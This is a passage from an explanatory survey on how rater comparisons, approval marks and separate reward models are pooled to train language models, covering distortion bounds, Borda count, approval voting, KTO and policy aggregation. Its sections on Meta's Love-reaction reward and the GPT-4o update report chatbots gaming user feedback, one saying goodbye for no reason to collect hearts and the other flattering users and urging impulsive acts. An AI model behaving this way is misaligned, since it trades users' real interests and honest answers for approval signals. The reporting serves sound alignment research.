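which is close to 1 when η is small and close to η/2 when it is large. The results also cover Nash learning, which trains towards a model whose responses no rival model's responses beat on average. Without a penalty for leaving the reference model, Nash learning always gives the Condorcet winner if there is one, and a mixture of responses when majorities form a cycle.

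| Method | Distortion for large η | Distortion at η = 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per rater | at least about η/2 | at least 2.34 |
| Nash learning | about η/2 | 2.34 |
| Borda count | between order η and order η² | between 3.1 and 5.5 |

To see why no method can do better than K, suppose that 2.3% of raters give one special response a utility of 1 and everything else 0. The other 97.7% give the special response 0 and everything else 0.01. With η = 4.6, the few strong preferences exactly balance the many weak ones, so raters split 50–50 on every pair of responses. The special response has 2.34 times the average utility of any other, but the data don't distinguish it, so any method will usually miss it if the list of responses is long. This resembles the grant example, where a few people need something badly and many would slightly rather not see it.

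The proof for Nash learning is short. Write U for average utility. The shape of the logistic curve implies that, for any x and y,

(win rate of x against y) − 1/2 ≤ (η/4) × U(x) − (σ(η) − 1/2) × U(y).

Here η/4 is the slope of the curve for tiny gaps in utility, and σ(η) − 1/2 is its average slope up to a gap of 1. The same inequality holds for models that mix responses. A Nash-trained model wins at least half its comparisons with any rival, including the model with the highest average utility. If x is the Nash-trained model and y is that best model, the left side is at least zero, so the best model's utility is at most K times the Nash-trained model's. The proof for Borda count has to use an average opponent, comparing it with the Borda winner and then with the best response. Each comparison contributes a factor of K, so the upper bound is K².

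These results rest on the strong assumptions that raters are a random sample of users, that they all share one η, and that it makes sense to add up utilities across people. The bounds in the table also assume unlimited comparisons on a single prompt. For Borda count, developers must draw the two responses in each pair independently. The goal is average utility, so a method can meet the bound while treating a minority badly.

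The most important assumption is that the noise in raters' choices tracks the strength of their preferences. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, object that this is hard to verify. If choices are noiseless, or if the noise follows a different formula, the worst case grows with the number of options.

Limiting how far the model may move from the reference model widens the gap between the methods. Nash learning keeps the bound K, measured against the best model within the same limit, while ordinary reward-model training can do exponentially worse as η grows. In the counterexample of Gölz and colleagues, nearly all comparisons involve a response c that the reference model almost never gives. The reward model fits those comparisons well but gets the order of a and b wrong, and the limit lets the fine-tuned model choose only between a and b. The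 counterexample relies on a large mismatch between the responses raters see and the ones the model gives. How ordinary training performs without that mismatch is an open problem.

These results favour Nash learning, although gaining support can sometimes hurt a response under that method. They also describe worst cases, and actual losses may be much smaller. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used real ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then measured utility with held-back ratings. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 for the group it served worst.

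Their own method reduced this to 1.08 by serving people in different groups different mixtures of coffees. The method requires knowing which groups each user belongs to, but the groups can overlap. Under this method, the admissions assistant would tell low-income students about the grant and leave it out for others, which no single ranking of responses can do.

### A good strategy that rarely comes first

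Comparisons can mislead training even when raters agree completely. Zhao and colleagues treat the problems a model must solve as voters and its strategies as candidates. In their example, the model can't tell three problems apart, so it must use the same strategy on all of them. The utilities below meet the example's conditions.

| Strategy | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Total utility | Borda score |
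|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 |
| Specialised | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 |

Borda count chooses the direct strategy, although the careful one is best overall. The careful strategy loses narrowly on the two easy problems and wins by a wide margin on the third, but Borda count gives that win no more weight than either narrow loss. Majority rule also picks the direct strategy, since it beats the careful one on two of the three problems.

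Borda count can pass over a compromise. With three options, an option that every rater ranks second gets half the maximum score, so it loses to any option that more than half the raters rank first.

Zhao and colleagues think this helps explain why preference data has done less for reasoning than for tone or safety. A model that backtracks stops to reconsider earlier steps, so its answers are longer and it often checks work that was already right. The researchers took 50 questions from reasoning and mathematics tests and chose two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, a language model standing in for a human rater, picked the answer without backtracking in a large majority of cases.

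Preferring the shorter answer is reasonable for any single pair, because both answers are correct. The harm comes on problems that only the careful approach would have solved. The experiment doesn't measure that harm, and human raters might judge differently, but it shows how reasonable individual judgements could train a model to stop using a careful approach that some problems require.

Zhao and colleagues suggest telling raters to call a tie unless one response is clearly better, which would remove the narrow losses in the example. They also recommend collecting a few numerical scores alongside the comparisons. In theory, the number of scores needed to keep distortion below a fixed limit grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies.

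## How would approval voting work as a training signal?

Many chatbots already collect something close to approval votes. A user who presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a response gives a yes or no to that response alone. Developers can also show raters several responses to a prompt and ask them to mark every one they find acceptable. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that feedback should be natural to give, informative about people's values, and usable for training. Yes/no marks are natural to give and usable for training, but how informative they are depends on where each rater draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable.

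### From yes/no marks to a reward

Suppose a share a of the raters who see response y approve it. A logistic model assumes that a rater approves y with probability σ(r(y)), where r(y) is the reward. The average cost of the marks is then

−a log σ(r) − (1 − a) log σ(−r).

This is the cost from the Borda proof, with the reward itself in place of the gap between two rewards. Its derivative is σ(r) − a, so the minimum is where σ(r) = a, which gives

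r(y) = log(a / (1 − a)).

The reward is the log-odds of the approval share. A share of 50% gives a reward of 0, 60% gives 0.41 and 80% gives 1.39. Log-odds rise with the share, so if comparable raters judge every response, the rewards rank the responses in the same order as approval voting. If all the raters approve of a response, or none do, the best-fitting reward is infinitely positive or negative, so developers again need a penalty on extreme rewards.

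A response's approval share is the fraction of raters who approve of it, calculated without reference to any other response. This reward can be interpreted on its own, whereas *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that a Bradley–Terry reward can be interpreted only relative to other responses to the same prompt. If the best response to a prompt has an approval share of 20%, developers learn that the model has no good answer to it, which they couldn't learn from rankings.

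### Where raters draw the line

In the running example, if the two raters who rank A first approve only A, the result depends on how many of the other three, who rank B first and A second, approve both A and B.

| Raters who approve both B and A | Marks for A | Marks for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | B |
| One | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| Two | 4 | 3 | A |
| Three | 5 | 3 | A |

The rankings are the same in every row, and every ballot is sincere, meaning nobody approves a response and rejects one they like better. Strong optimisation magnifies the difference. With equal reference probabilities and β = 0.1, the ideal fine-tuned model favours B over A by about 3,300 to 1 in the first row, and A over B by about 18,000 to 1 in the third.

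Any response can win on sincere ballots, unless every rater prefers some other response to it. If every rater approves only response x and the responses they prefer to it, x gets a mark from everyone, and any other response gets marks only from the raters who prefer it to x. In the earlier example about banning cars from city centres, "yes" wins with three marks if everyone approves only their favourite answer, and the balanced answer wins with five if everyone approves two. If the three raters who favour "yes" approve everything except the refusal, and the other two approve only "no", then "no" wins with five marks, although a majority prefers both "yes" and the balanced answer to it.

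The cut-off can be useful, though, because it carries some information about how strongly people feel. A rater who approves both A and B in effect abstains between them. In the third row of the table, two of B's supporters abstain, and A wins two to one among the rest. That seems a good result if those two hardly mind which response they get. In the earlier example with utilities, if raters approved anything worth at least 0.5 to them, approval voting would choose the better response whether the majority valued A at 0.9 or at 0.1. Neither Borda count nor majority rule does so in both cases.

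Approval voting could also help in the college admissions assistant example, because the high-income customers may find a response acceptable whether or not it mentions the Pell Grant. If the low-income students approve only the version that mentions the grant, that version wins with 100% approval to 80%.

All this assumes that raters have similar standards for approval. If some approve only their favourite and others approve anything inoffensive, the approvals partly reflect how lenient each rater is. One remedy is to estimate each rater's leniency and subtract it. *Aggregation* describes how this works in Community Notes, where users rate notes added to social media posts. Its model attributes each rating to the rater's general positivity, the note's quality, and how well the note fits the rater's political outlook, and it selects notes by the quality term. A note therefore needs support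 from people who usually disagree. But correcting for leniency doesn't show which of two responses a rater prefers if the rater approved both or neither.

### Fixing the number of marks, or using grades

Developers could instead require each rater to mark exactly k responses. This gives every rater the same number of marks, but developers now choose the cut-off. In the running example, B wins by three marks to two when k = 1, and A wins by five to three when k = 2. Adding the two results gives 7 points for A, 6 for B and 2 for C, which are their Borda scores. Adding the marks for every k from 1 to one less than the number of responses always gives the Borda scores, because a rater who ranks j responses below a given response marks it at exactly j of those values of k.

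With a fixed k, raters must mark k responses even if every response is bad, and near-copies split the marks. Suppose the sample contains A, two paraphrases of A, B and C, with k = 2. If raters don't care which version of A they mark, each version gets 2.3 marks on average, while B still gets three and wins.

Grades, such as scores from 1 to 7, let raters express more than a yes or a no. If the reward model minimises squared error, the best reward for a response is its average grade. But people use scales differently. One person's 3 may be another's 4, which is partly why Wang and colleagues prefer yes/no labels.

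Grades and comparisons can also disagree. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both for the same pairs of responses and found that they conflicted in 58% of 500 human comparisons. Some of these conflicts arose because one format recorded a tie and the other didn't. They then trained a reward model on each kind of feedback from the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo, and used each to pick the best of several responses. When people compared the chosen responses with a reference response, the model trained on comparisons improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on grades by 5.3. When people graded the responses, the gains were about 4 and 5 points respectively. Each reward model therefore outperformed the other when people evaluated responses in the format it was trained on.

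Using both grades and comparisons may work better than choosing one. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) adds grades to the comparisons used in DPO and reports better results than earlier methods that combined the two.

### When only some users vote

The derivation assumes that every response gets a mark from each of a comparable group of raters. Thumbs data break this assumption because most users never press either button. Let p be the chance that a user who approves of a response presses thumbs-up, and q the chance that one who disapproves presses thumbs-down. If developers ignore the silent users, the fitted reward is

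r(y) = log(a / (1 − a)) + log(p / q).

Low turnout alone doesn't change the order of the responses. If p/q is the same for every response, the extra term is a constant and cancels out of every comparison. The order can change when p/q varies, for example because one response's supporters are keener to vote. Suppose 80% of users approve of A and 60% approve of B. If 20% of those who approve of B vote on it, and the voting rate is 5% otherwise, the recorded approval shares are 80% for A and 86% for B, so B gets the higher reward.

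Treating a missing reaction as disapproval causes other problems. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users of Meta's chatbot can leave. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one, and the researchers labelled all the others 0. A response that a user found useful but didn't react to therefore got the same label as one the user hated. The researchers also sampled the data so that 10% of the examples had a heart. This doesn't change the ranking, because it raises every response's log-odds by the same amount.

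The reward model predicted Love reactions well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of Love reactions. But it sometimes penalised appropriate refusals, since people seldom give a Love reaction when the chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the data barely helped, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward to correct this.

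They then trained chatbots on a mixture of helpfulness, safety and Love rewards, and tested them on live users. With a weight of 0.1 on the Love reward, hearts rose by 9.7% and the average helpfulness score fell by 4%. With a weight of 0.3, hearts rose by 28%, but only to about 13 per 10,000 messages, and helpfulness fell by 16%. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes said goodbye for no reason. Users often leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, so the model had learned when users vote as well as what they like.

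Uneven exposure can change the result even when everyone votes. Suppose A beats B by four marks to three, as in the ballots above, but a system that has learned its users' tastes shows B only to the three raters who rank it first. B's approval share is then 100% and A's is 80%. Comparisons are less vulnerable because the same rater judges both responses, so any leniency cancels out.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may also come from different kinds of prompts. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, consider a model that writes well and codes badly. Most of its thumbs-up come from writing prompts and most of its thumbs-down from coding prompts, so the training signal may mix up the quality of a response with the difficulty of its subject. They train a small classifier to estimate how likely each prompt is to come from the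 thumbs-up data, then give more weight to thumbs-down on prompts that resemble the thumbs-up prompts. In a simulation with one small model, this correction and a shift in the rewards together raised the win rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo from 12.2% to 16.2%.

Pairing responses to the same prompt also removes differences between prompts. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares fitting numerical scores directly with fitting the differences between scores for the same prompt. It proves that taking differences removes any bias that affects all the responses to a prompt equally. For linear models, however, taking differences can also make the estimates noisier, so neither approach is always better.

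### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began a full rollback on 28 April.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users' feedback can favour agreeable responses, and the company thinks this probably amplified the shift. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI said only that each change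 "may have played a part".

OpenAI released the model even though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, because it did well in a trial with a small number of users. Such trials use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of their measures, so they can share the faults of a reward based on those ratings.

Having every user vote might not have helped if most users like being flattered at the moment they vote. Switching to comparisons wouldn't necessarily help either, because people would still judge a response before seeing the consequences of following it. Wang and colleagues note that reward models trained on human preferences can also give high rewards to responses that match a user's beliefs.

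### How approval voting compares with Borda count

| | Approval voting | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| Information used | Which responses are acceptable | The order of all responses |
| Judgements by one rater on ten responses | 10 yes/no marks | A full ranking, or up to 45 comparisons |
| Effect of near-copies on other scores | None, if raters' cut-offs stay put | Can change the winner |
| Response that loses every majority contest | Can win | Cannot win |

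An approval ballot doesn't record which of two approved responses a rater prefers, while a ranking omits whether the rater considers any response good enough. Ranking many responses takes more work than approving them but provides more information, since ten responses allow about 3.6 million rankings and only 1,024 approval ballots.

Approval voting handles near-copies of an answer better than Borda count does. Under free approval, A keeps its four marks and B its three in the running example, however many paraphrases developers add. This protection is incomplete, because raters who see four versions of one answer may judge them more harshly. A neural network also gets more training examples from the near-copies, and may fit those at the expense of others.

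Approval voting is less reliable at picking the response a majority prefers. If raters only distinguish between responses they like and responses they don't, the response with the most approvals also wins every head-to-head majority vote, because raters who like both or neither of two responses have no preference between them. With finer preferences, the most-approved response can lose every such vote. Suppose seven raters each approve only their favourite. Three choose x, two choose y and two choose z, and the four who chose y or z all rank x last. Response x wins with three approvals, although it loses to both y and z by four to three.

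### Training on yes/no feedback

The best-known method for training a language model directly on yes/no feedback is Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, from Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*. Its name refers to two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. For each response, let

s = σ(β × (log(new probability / reference probability) − z)),

where z is an estimate of how far the whole model has moved from the reference model, and β plays a similar role to the one it has in DPO. With the default weights, an approved response costs 1 − s and a rejected one costs s. If a share a of raters approve, the average cost is

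a(1 − s) + (1 − a)s = a + (1 − 2a)s.

The loss keeps falling as s rises if a is above one half, and as s drops if a is below one half. With z held fixed, KTO therefore pushes s up for every response that most raters approve and down for the rest, and s never settles at the log-odds. The approval share still affects the strength of the push, which is initially three times as strong at 80% approval as at 60%. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO resolves contradictory feedback in the majority's favour by default, and that many theories of fairness would reject this.

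Several experiments compare KTO with DPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained the same starting model with each method on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated ratings. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) used programs that had passed or failed tests, and *Bathys* (2026) trained agents to search the web. The scores below are percentages.

| Test | Source | KTO | DPO |
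|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | Ethayarajh and colleagues | 53.5 | 40.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | Ethayarajh and colleagues | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* | 82.3 | 81.7 |
| BrowseComp (web search), smaller model | *Bathys* | 57.0 | 49.5 |
| BrowseComp (web search), larger model | *Bathys* | 66.5 | 63.5 |

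KTO is ahead in every row, but some of the gaps are tiny. The search tests used 200 questions, so the larger model's lead is six answers and could easily be chance. On LiveCodeBench, another programming test, DPO scored 14.2% and KTO 13.8%. Jung and colleagues found that on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, KTO improved the win rate only about half as much as DPO did.

KTO doesn't seem to need paired responses. When Ethayarajh and colleagues halved the data by keeping just one response per prompt, KTO still scored 50.0% on GSM8K. Researchers have since extended KTO to other kinds of model. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025), for example, applies it to language models that don't write their text one word at a time.

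Jung and colleagues offer one explanation of why yes/no training works. For any rewards r(x) and r(y),

−log σ(r(x) − r(y)) < −log σ(r(x)) − log σ(−r(y)).

The DPO loss when a rater prefers x to y is never larger than the loss for labelling x "yes" and y "no", so making the second loss small also makes the first small. But different rewards may minimize the two losses, so this doesn't show that approval voting and Borda count choose the same response when raters disagree.

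We can learn little about approval voting from most of these experiments because their labels aren't real approvals. Ethayarajh and colleagues split each comparison in two, labelling the preferred response "yes" and the other "no", although no rater had said whether either was acceptable. With these labels, a response's approval share is its win rate, so a logistic model trained on them would reproduce the Borda order. Jung and colleagues made their thumbs data from helpfulness scores, counting 5 as a yes and anything lower as a no, so the researchers chose the cut-off. The programming labels come from tests, so they can't reflect differences in values.

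Wang and colleagues came closer to real yes/no judgements. They used a language model to turn written feedback from more than 7,000 people on single responses into yes/no labels on specific qualities, such as whether a response was clear. Reward models trained on these labels did better than Bradley–Terry models trained on matched data. But they kept a quality only when the other raters of the same response had mentioned a similar one, which reduced 1.2 million labels to about 100,000. This filter is useful for finding reliable labels, but it removes many of the cases where raters care about different things.

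No published experiment appears to directly test approval voting as a rule for pooling disagreeing raters' preferences into a reward. To run one, researchers could have the same raters approve and rank the same responses, train one reward model on the approvals and another on the rankings, and compare the resulting fine-tuned models on prompts where the raters disagree.

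## Is it better to pool the votes or to average separate reward models?

Instead of training one reward model on everyone's comparisons, developers can train a separate model for each rater or group of raters and average the outputs. Averaging can find the response with the highest average utility, which pooled comparisons sometimes miss. But the average means little unless the separate rewards are on the same scale, and comparisons rarely show whether they are.

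### Three designs

Suppose the five raters in the running example value the responses as follows.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the two raters who rank A first | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Each of the three raters who rank B first | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2.3 | 3 | 1 |

In the pooled design, developers train one reward model on all the comparisons. The model ranks the responses in the same order as a Borda count, so A wins by 7 points to 6.

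In the averaging design, developers train one reward model for each of the five raters and average the five rewards for each response. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues describe each rater as having an implicit reward function that nobody observes, and the five models are meant to estimate those functions. If the estimates are accurate, B wins with an average reward of 3 to 2.3.

In the counting design, developers also train five models, but use each one only to rank the responses or to mark the acceptable ones. They then apply a voting rule to these ballots. Borda count picks A, the Copeland rule picks B, and the result of approval voting depends on the cut-offs for an acceptable response.

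Even when counting the separate models' votes gives the same result as pooling, it lets developers choose the voting rule instead of accepting the one that the loss implies. It also gives each rater one ballot, however many pairs they judged. The main drawback is that each model has little data, since it learns from only one person's judgements. In CoVal, nobody ranked responses to more than 20 prompts.

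A model for each group has more data to learn from, but someone has to define the groups. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) note in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that demographic and ideological traits explain only part of the variation in preferences, and that raters who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply.

Developers can find the average without training several models. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a single model learns average utility if developers fit it to raters' utilities by least squares. But raters give comparisons rather than utilities, so developers have to infer the utilities.

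### Why the scale matters

Doubling the scale of one of the two raters who favour A changes that rater's values for the responses to 2, 0 and 1. The rater's ranking and the relative gaps between the responses stay the same, but A's total rises to 3.3 while B's stays at 3, so A wins.

This can happen without anyone's values changing, because of how the Bradley–Terry model turns choices into rewards. Suppose raters choose as in the distortion model, where η measures how consistently a rater's choices follow their utility u. A reward model trained on enough of one rater's comparisons will learn η × u, plus a constant. If all five raters have the same η, the average reward is proportional to average utility, so averaging gives the right order.

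If one of the two raters who favour A has η = 9.2 and everyone else has 4.6, that rater picks A over B 99.99% of the time rather than 99%, and that rater's reward model gives rewards twice as large. A then wins because one rater makes fewer mistakes. Developers would need several hundred comparisons of the same pair, all from this rater, to measure the difference reliably.

Many raters would never waver between A and B. Their comparisons fail Ford's condition, so the size of the fitted rewards depends on the penalty or on when training stops. With the squared penalty, a rater who consistently ranks three responses gets three evenly spaced rewards. If all five raters judge the same number of pairs, their rewards also have the same spread. When each rater's rewards are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the totals are 3.5 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C. These are half the Borda scores, so averaging separate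 reward models can give the same result as Borda count.

Pooling and averaging can disagree even about a single pair. *Who can we trust?* (2026), a paper on combining the judgements of several language models, shows that fitting one Bradley–Terry model to all the judges' probabilities is equivalent to averaging the probabilities first. The Bradley–Terry loss is linear in a judge's probability p of preferring one response, so the sum over the judges depends only on the average p. Averaging separate rewards instead averages the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which grow without limit as p approaches 1.

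Suppose two raters pick A over B 99% of the time, and the other three pick B 90% of the time. The average probability of picking A is 46%, so the pooled reward puts B ahead. The average log-odds are 0.52 in A's favour, so averaging separate reward models puts A ahead. If the first two raters are more consistent because they care more, averaging reflects that strength of preference and pooling loses it, but if they are just more careful, averaging gives them extra weight for no good reason.

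*Who can we trust?* proposes fitting a separate scale for each judge and interprets that scale as a measure of the judge's reliability. This is useful when all the judges are trying to answer the same question. But when judges have different values, we can't tell from the scale whether a judge is careful or feels strongly.

Inferring people's rewards from their behaviour doesn't make those rewards comparable either. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, point out that a person's best course of action stays the same if all their rewards double or rise by a constant. Behaviour therefore can't be used to recover the scale or zero point of the rewards. The researchers also note that economists and moral philosophers have long been sceptical about comparing utility between people.

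### What the remedies discard

Several methods limit the influence of a single rater's scale. They produce different winners in the example, and each ignores something that might matter.

| Method | Winner | Winner after one A-first rater's scale doubles | What the method ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the values | B | A | Nothing, if the scale is common |
| Rescale each rater's values to run from 0 to 1, then add | B | B | How much each rater has at stake |
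| Take the median value | B | B | How strongly the minority feels |
| Take the lowest value | A | A | How many raters hold each view |
| Borda count | A | A | The size of the gaps between places |

Rescaling gives every rater's favourite response the same value. In the college admissions example, this hides how much more the low-income students have at stake. With only two responses to compare, rescaling turns every rater's values into a 0 and a 1. Each response's total is then the number of raters who prefer it, so the response without the grant wins by 80 to 20.

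The result also depends on which responses are in the sample. Suppose developers add a fourth response, D, which the three raters who favour B value at −9 and the other two value at 0. After rescaling, B is still worth 1 to each of its three supporters, but A's value to them rises from 0.1 to 0.91. D comes last, but adding it makes A win by 4.73 to 3, although no rater has changed their mind about A or B.

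Rescaling can also magnify noise. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a related problem, in which a language model judges a response against a list of criteria and developers average the scores. The judge separates good from bad responses by a wider margin on some criteria than on others, so the researchers used the correct labels to give every criterion the same average margin. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of response sets in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another, because dividing by a small margin enlarged the errors on the criteria that were hardest for the judge. Similarly, a rater whose rewards hardly vary may have little at stake or may have answered almost at random, and in the second case rescaling would amplify the randomness.

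The median avoids the influence of one very large scale, so it is also an attractive defence against raters who exaggerate. In the example, the medians are 0.1 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, but they would be the same even if the two raters who favour A valued B at −100.

Max-min methods choose whatever is best for the worst-off rater or group. If the model always gives the same response, that is A, since B and C are each worth 0 to someone. But a language model can also mix its responses. If it gives A 53% of the time and B 47%, each rater in both groups gets an average value of 0.53, which is the highest the worse-off group can reach. The mix would be the same whatever the size of each group, even if one had a single member and the other had a thousand.

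Max-min still depends on the scale of each rater's values. If the two raters who favour A both had values twice as large, they would seem better off, and the model would give A only 34% of the time. Adding up the values would instead favour those two raters. But if the values measured losses rather than gains, a larger scale would make a group seem worse off, and max-min would favour it.

A smooth relative of max-min comes from Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They combined a reward for helpfulness with one for harmlessness, but the arithmetic also works for raters. Instead of adding the rewards, they add

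log σ(r(y) − r(reference response)).

If the judgements are independent, this sum is the logarithm of the probability that y beats the reference response on every quality. One of their examples compares a response that beats the reference 90% of the time on both qualities with one that beats it 45% of the time on the first and 99% on the second. The raw rewards give both responses the same total, but the transformed rewards favour the first by odds of 1.8 to 1 when β = 1.

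With C as the reference and η = 4.6, A has a 19% chance of beating C according to all five raters, and B has less than 1%. C scores 3%, because it ties with itself and each tie counts as half. So this method ranks the refusal above the response that three of the five raters like best. That may be right for harmful content, where one serious objection should often be enough, but it seems too cautious for a question about universal basic income.

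Wang and colleagues tested the transformation on a small version of Google's PaLM 2 language model. Summing the transformed rewards improved helpfulness and harmlessness together more than summing the raw rewards did, at every strength of the penalty for departing from the reference model. Part of the gain came from limiting very high rewards. Raising a response's chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% multiplies its odds by 10 under the raw reward, but by only 1.01 under the transformed one.

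### Voting over every possible policy

Alamdari and colleagues show how to apply Borda count and approval voting to whole policies. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Everyone faces the same environment but has their own rewards, so people rank the policies differently.

The first obstacle is that there are too many policies to list and rank. A problem with 243 situations and six actions has about 10^189 policies, not counting those that use randomness. Instead, the researchers represent a policy by how often it leads to each combination of situation and action. The possible policies then form a solid shape with flat faces, and a person's average reward changes linearly across it. A flat cut through the shape separates the policies that the person likes less than a given policy from those they like more.

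Instead of a rank, each person gives a policy the fraction of the shape's volume on the worse side of the cut. A policy's Borda score is the sum of these fractions over all people. In approval voting, a person approves a policy if the fraction is at least α, so with α = 0.9 they approve any policy that they prefer to at least 90% of the alternatives. Doubling someone's rewards or adding a constant to them doesn't move the cuts, so the scale of their rewards doesn't affect the result.

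For a single prompt with three responses, the shape is a triangle of mixtures, with a corner for each response. Suppose a rater values their favourite at 1, their second choice at m and their last choice at 0. The fraction of mixtures worth less than v to this rater is

v² / m if v is at most m, and 1 − (1 − v)² / (1 − m) if v is larger.

In the running example, a policy of always giving A gets 1 from each of its two supporters and 0.1 from each of the other three raters, for a total of 2.3. Always giving B gets 3. These are the totals of the original values, and they put B ahead, whereas Borda count over the three responses puts A ahead. The results differ because rankings of mixtures reflect how strong raters' preferences are. For example, a rater who values A at 0.1 would rather have a mixture of 20% B and 80% C than be sure of getting A.

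A mixture of about 60% A and 40% B gets the highest Borda score, 3.39. The result of approval voting depends on α. With α = 0.9, no mixture satisfies both groups, so B's three supporters decide the result. Among the mixtures they approve, always giving B has the highest total value. With α = 0.5, all five raters approve an even mixture of A and B.

This method compares how strong a person's preferences are relative to each other, but not relative to other people's. In the grant example, which has only two responses to mix, Borda count over the mixtures again favors the response the 80% prefer. The volumes also depend on how developers list the options. Listing paraphrases of A as separate options would increase the share of the shape in which A is common, so near-copies could still change the result.

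Alamdari and colleagues also assess fairness using the fraction of all policies, measured by volume, that each person ranks below the chosen one. They prove that some policy always achieves a fraction of at least 1/e, or about 37%, for everyone. The policy at the shape's centre of gravity does so, because any flat cut through that point leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. But the choice of that policy doesn't depend on what people want, so their max-quantile rule picks the policy that makes the lowest fraction for any person as high as possible. In the running example, this gives almost the same 60–40 mixture as Borda count.

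The policy with the most approvals can be hard to find. If α is at most 1/e, an efficient method finds a policy that everyone can approve. If α is above 7/8, finding the policy with the most approvals is NP-hard, so no efficient method works in all cases unless P = NP. When people approve only the policies that are best for them, even getting reasonably close to the maximum number of approvals is hard.

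The proof of this last result turns a network into a policy problem. Each point in the network becomes a person, and each link becomes a situation in which the policy has to favour one of the two people it joins. A policy can be ideal for several people only if no link joins any two of them. Finding the most popular policy is therefore the same as finding the largest set of points with no links between them, which is a standard hard problem. The researchers suspect that Borda count is NP-hard too, but the question remains open.

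These results concern the worst case, and standard optimisation software solved each problem in the researchers' simulation in under ten minutes. The simulation has an inspector who looks after five warehouses and can check at most one at a time. An unchecked warehouse tends to go from normal to risky, and then to have an incident. Each person cares about certain warehouses and loses reward when incidents happen there. The researchers randomly gave people's penalties very different scales. They then scored each person's outcome from 0 (the worst possible policy for that person) to 1 (the best).

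The Gini index below measures inequality, where 0 means everyone does equally well. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of people's results, so higher is better. The figures are averages over ten random versions of the problem.

| Rule | Gini index, five people with one warehouse each | Nash welfare | Gini index, ten people with random sets of warehouses | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum of rewards | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
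| Worst-off person first | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Approval, α = 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| Approval, α = 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Borda count | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

Summing the rewards almost ignored one person. Putting the worst-off person first did badly too, probably because the people with the largest penalties always appeared worst off. Borda count came close to the max-quantile rule, although nobody designed it to be fair.

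The simulation is strong evidence against adding up rewards whose scales are arbitrary, but weaker evidence against averaging in general. The researchers applied the first two rules to the raw rewards, then judged every rule on rescaled results. They did not test the obvious alternative, summing the rescaled rewards. If the larger penalties had reflected larger stakes, giving more weight to the people with those penalties might have been right.

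The method is also far from ready for language models. Alamdari and colleagues say it will need better algorithms to handle more than thousands of people, situations and actions, and a language model is in a new situation after every word it generates.

### A few reward models that match the split

Developers may not know who made each comparison, or may have too few comparisons from each rater to train separate models. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards*, Halpern and colleagues train a small set of reward models without using raters' identities. They give each model a weight and aim for pairwise calibration, meaning that for any two responses x and y, the total weight of the models that score x above y equals the share of raters who prefer x to y.

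In the running example, two models together reproduce all three win rates exactly, which no single set of Bradley–Terry rewards can do. One model ranks the responses A, C, B and has a weight of 0.4, and the other ranks them B, A, C and has a weight of 0.6.

An ensemble doesn't need to grow with the number of raters. If developers could draw k raters at random and copy each one's preferences in a separate model, the average squared error on any pair would be at most 1/(4k), or 0.01 with 25 models. But finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for one prompt with known win rates.

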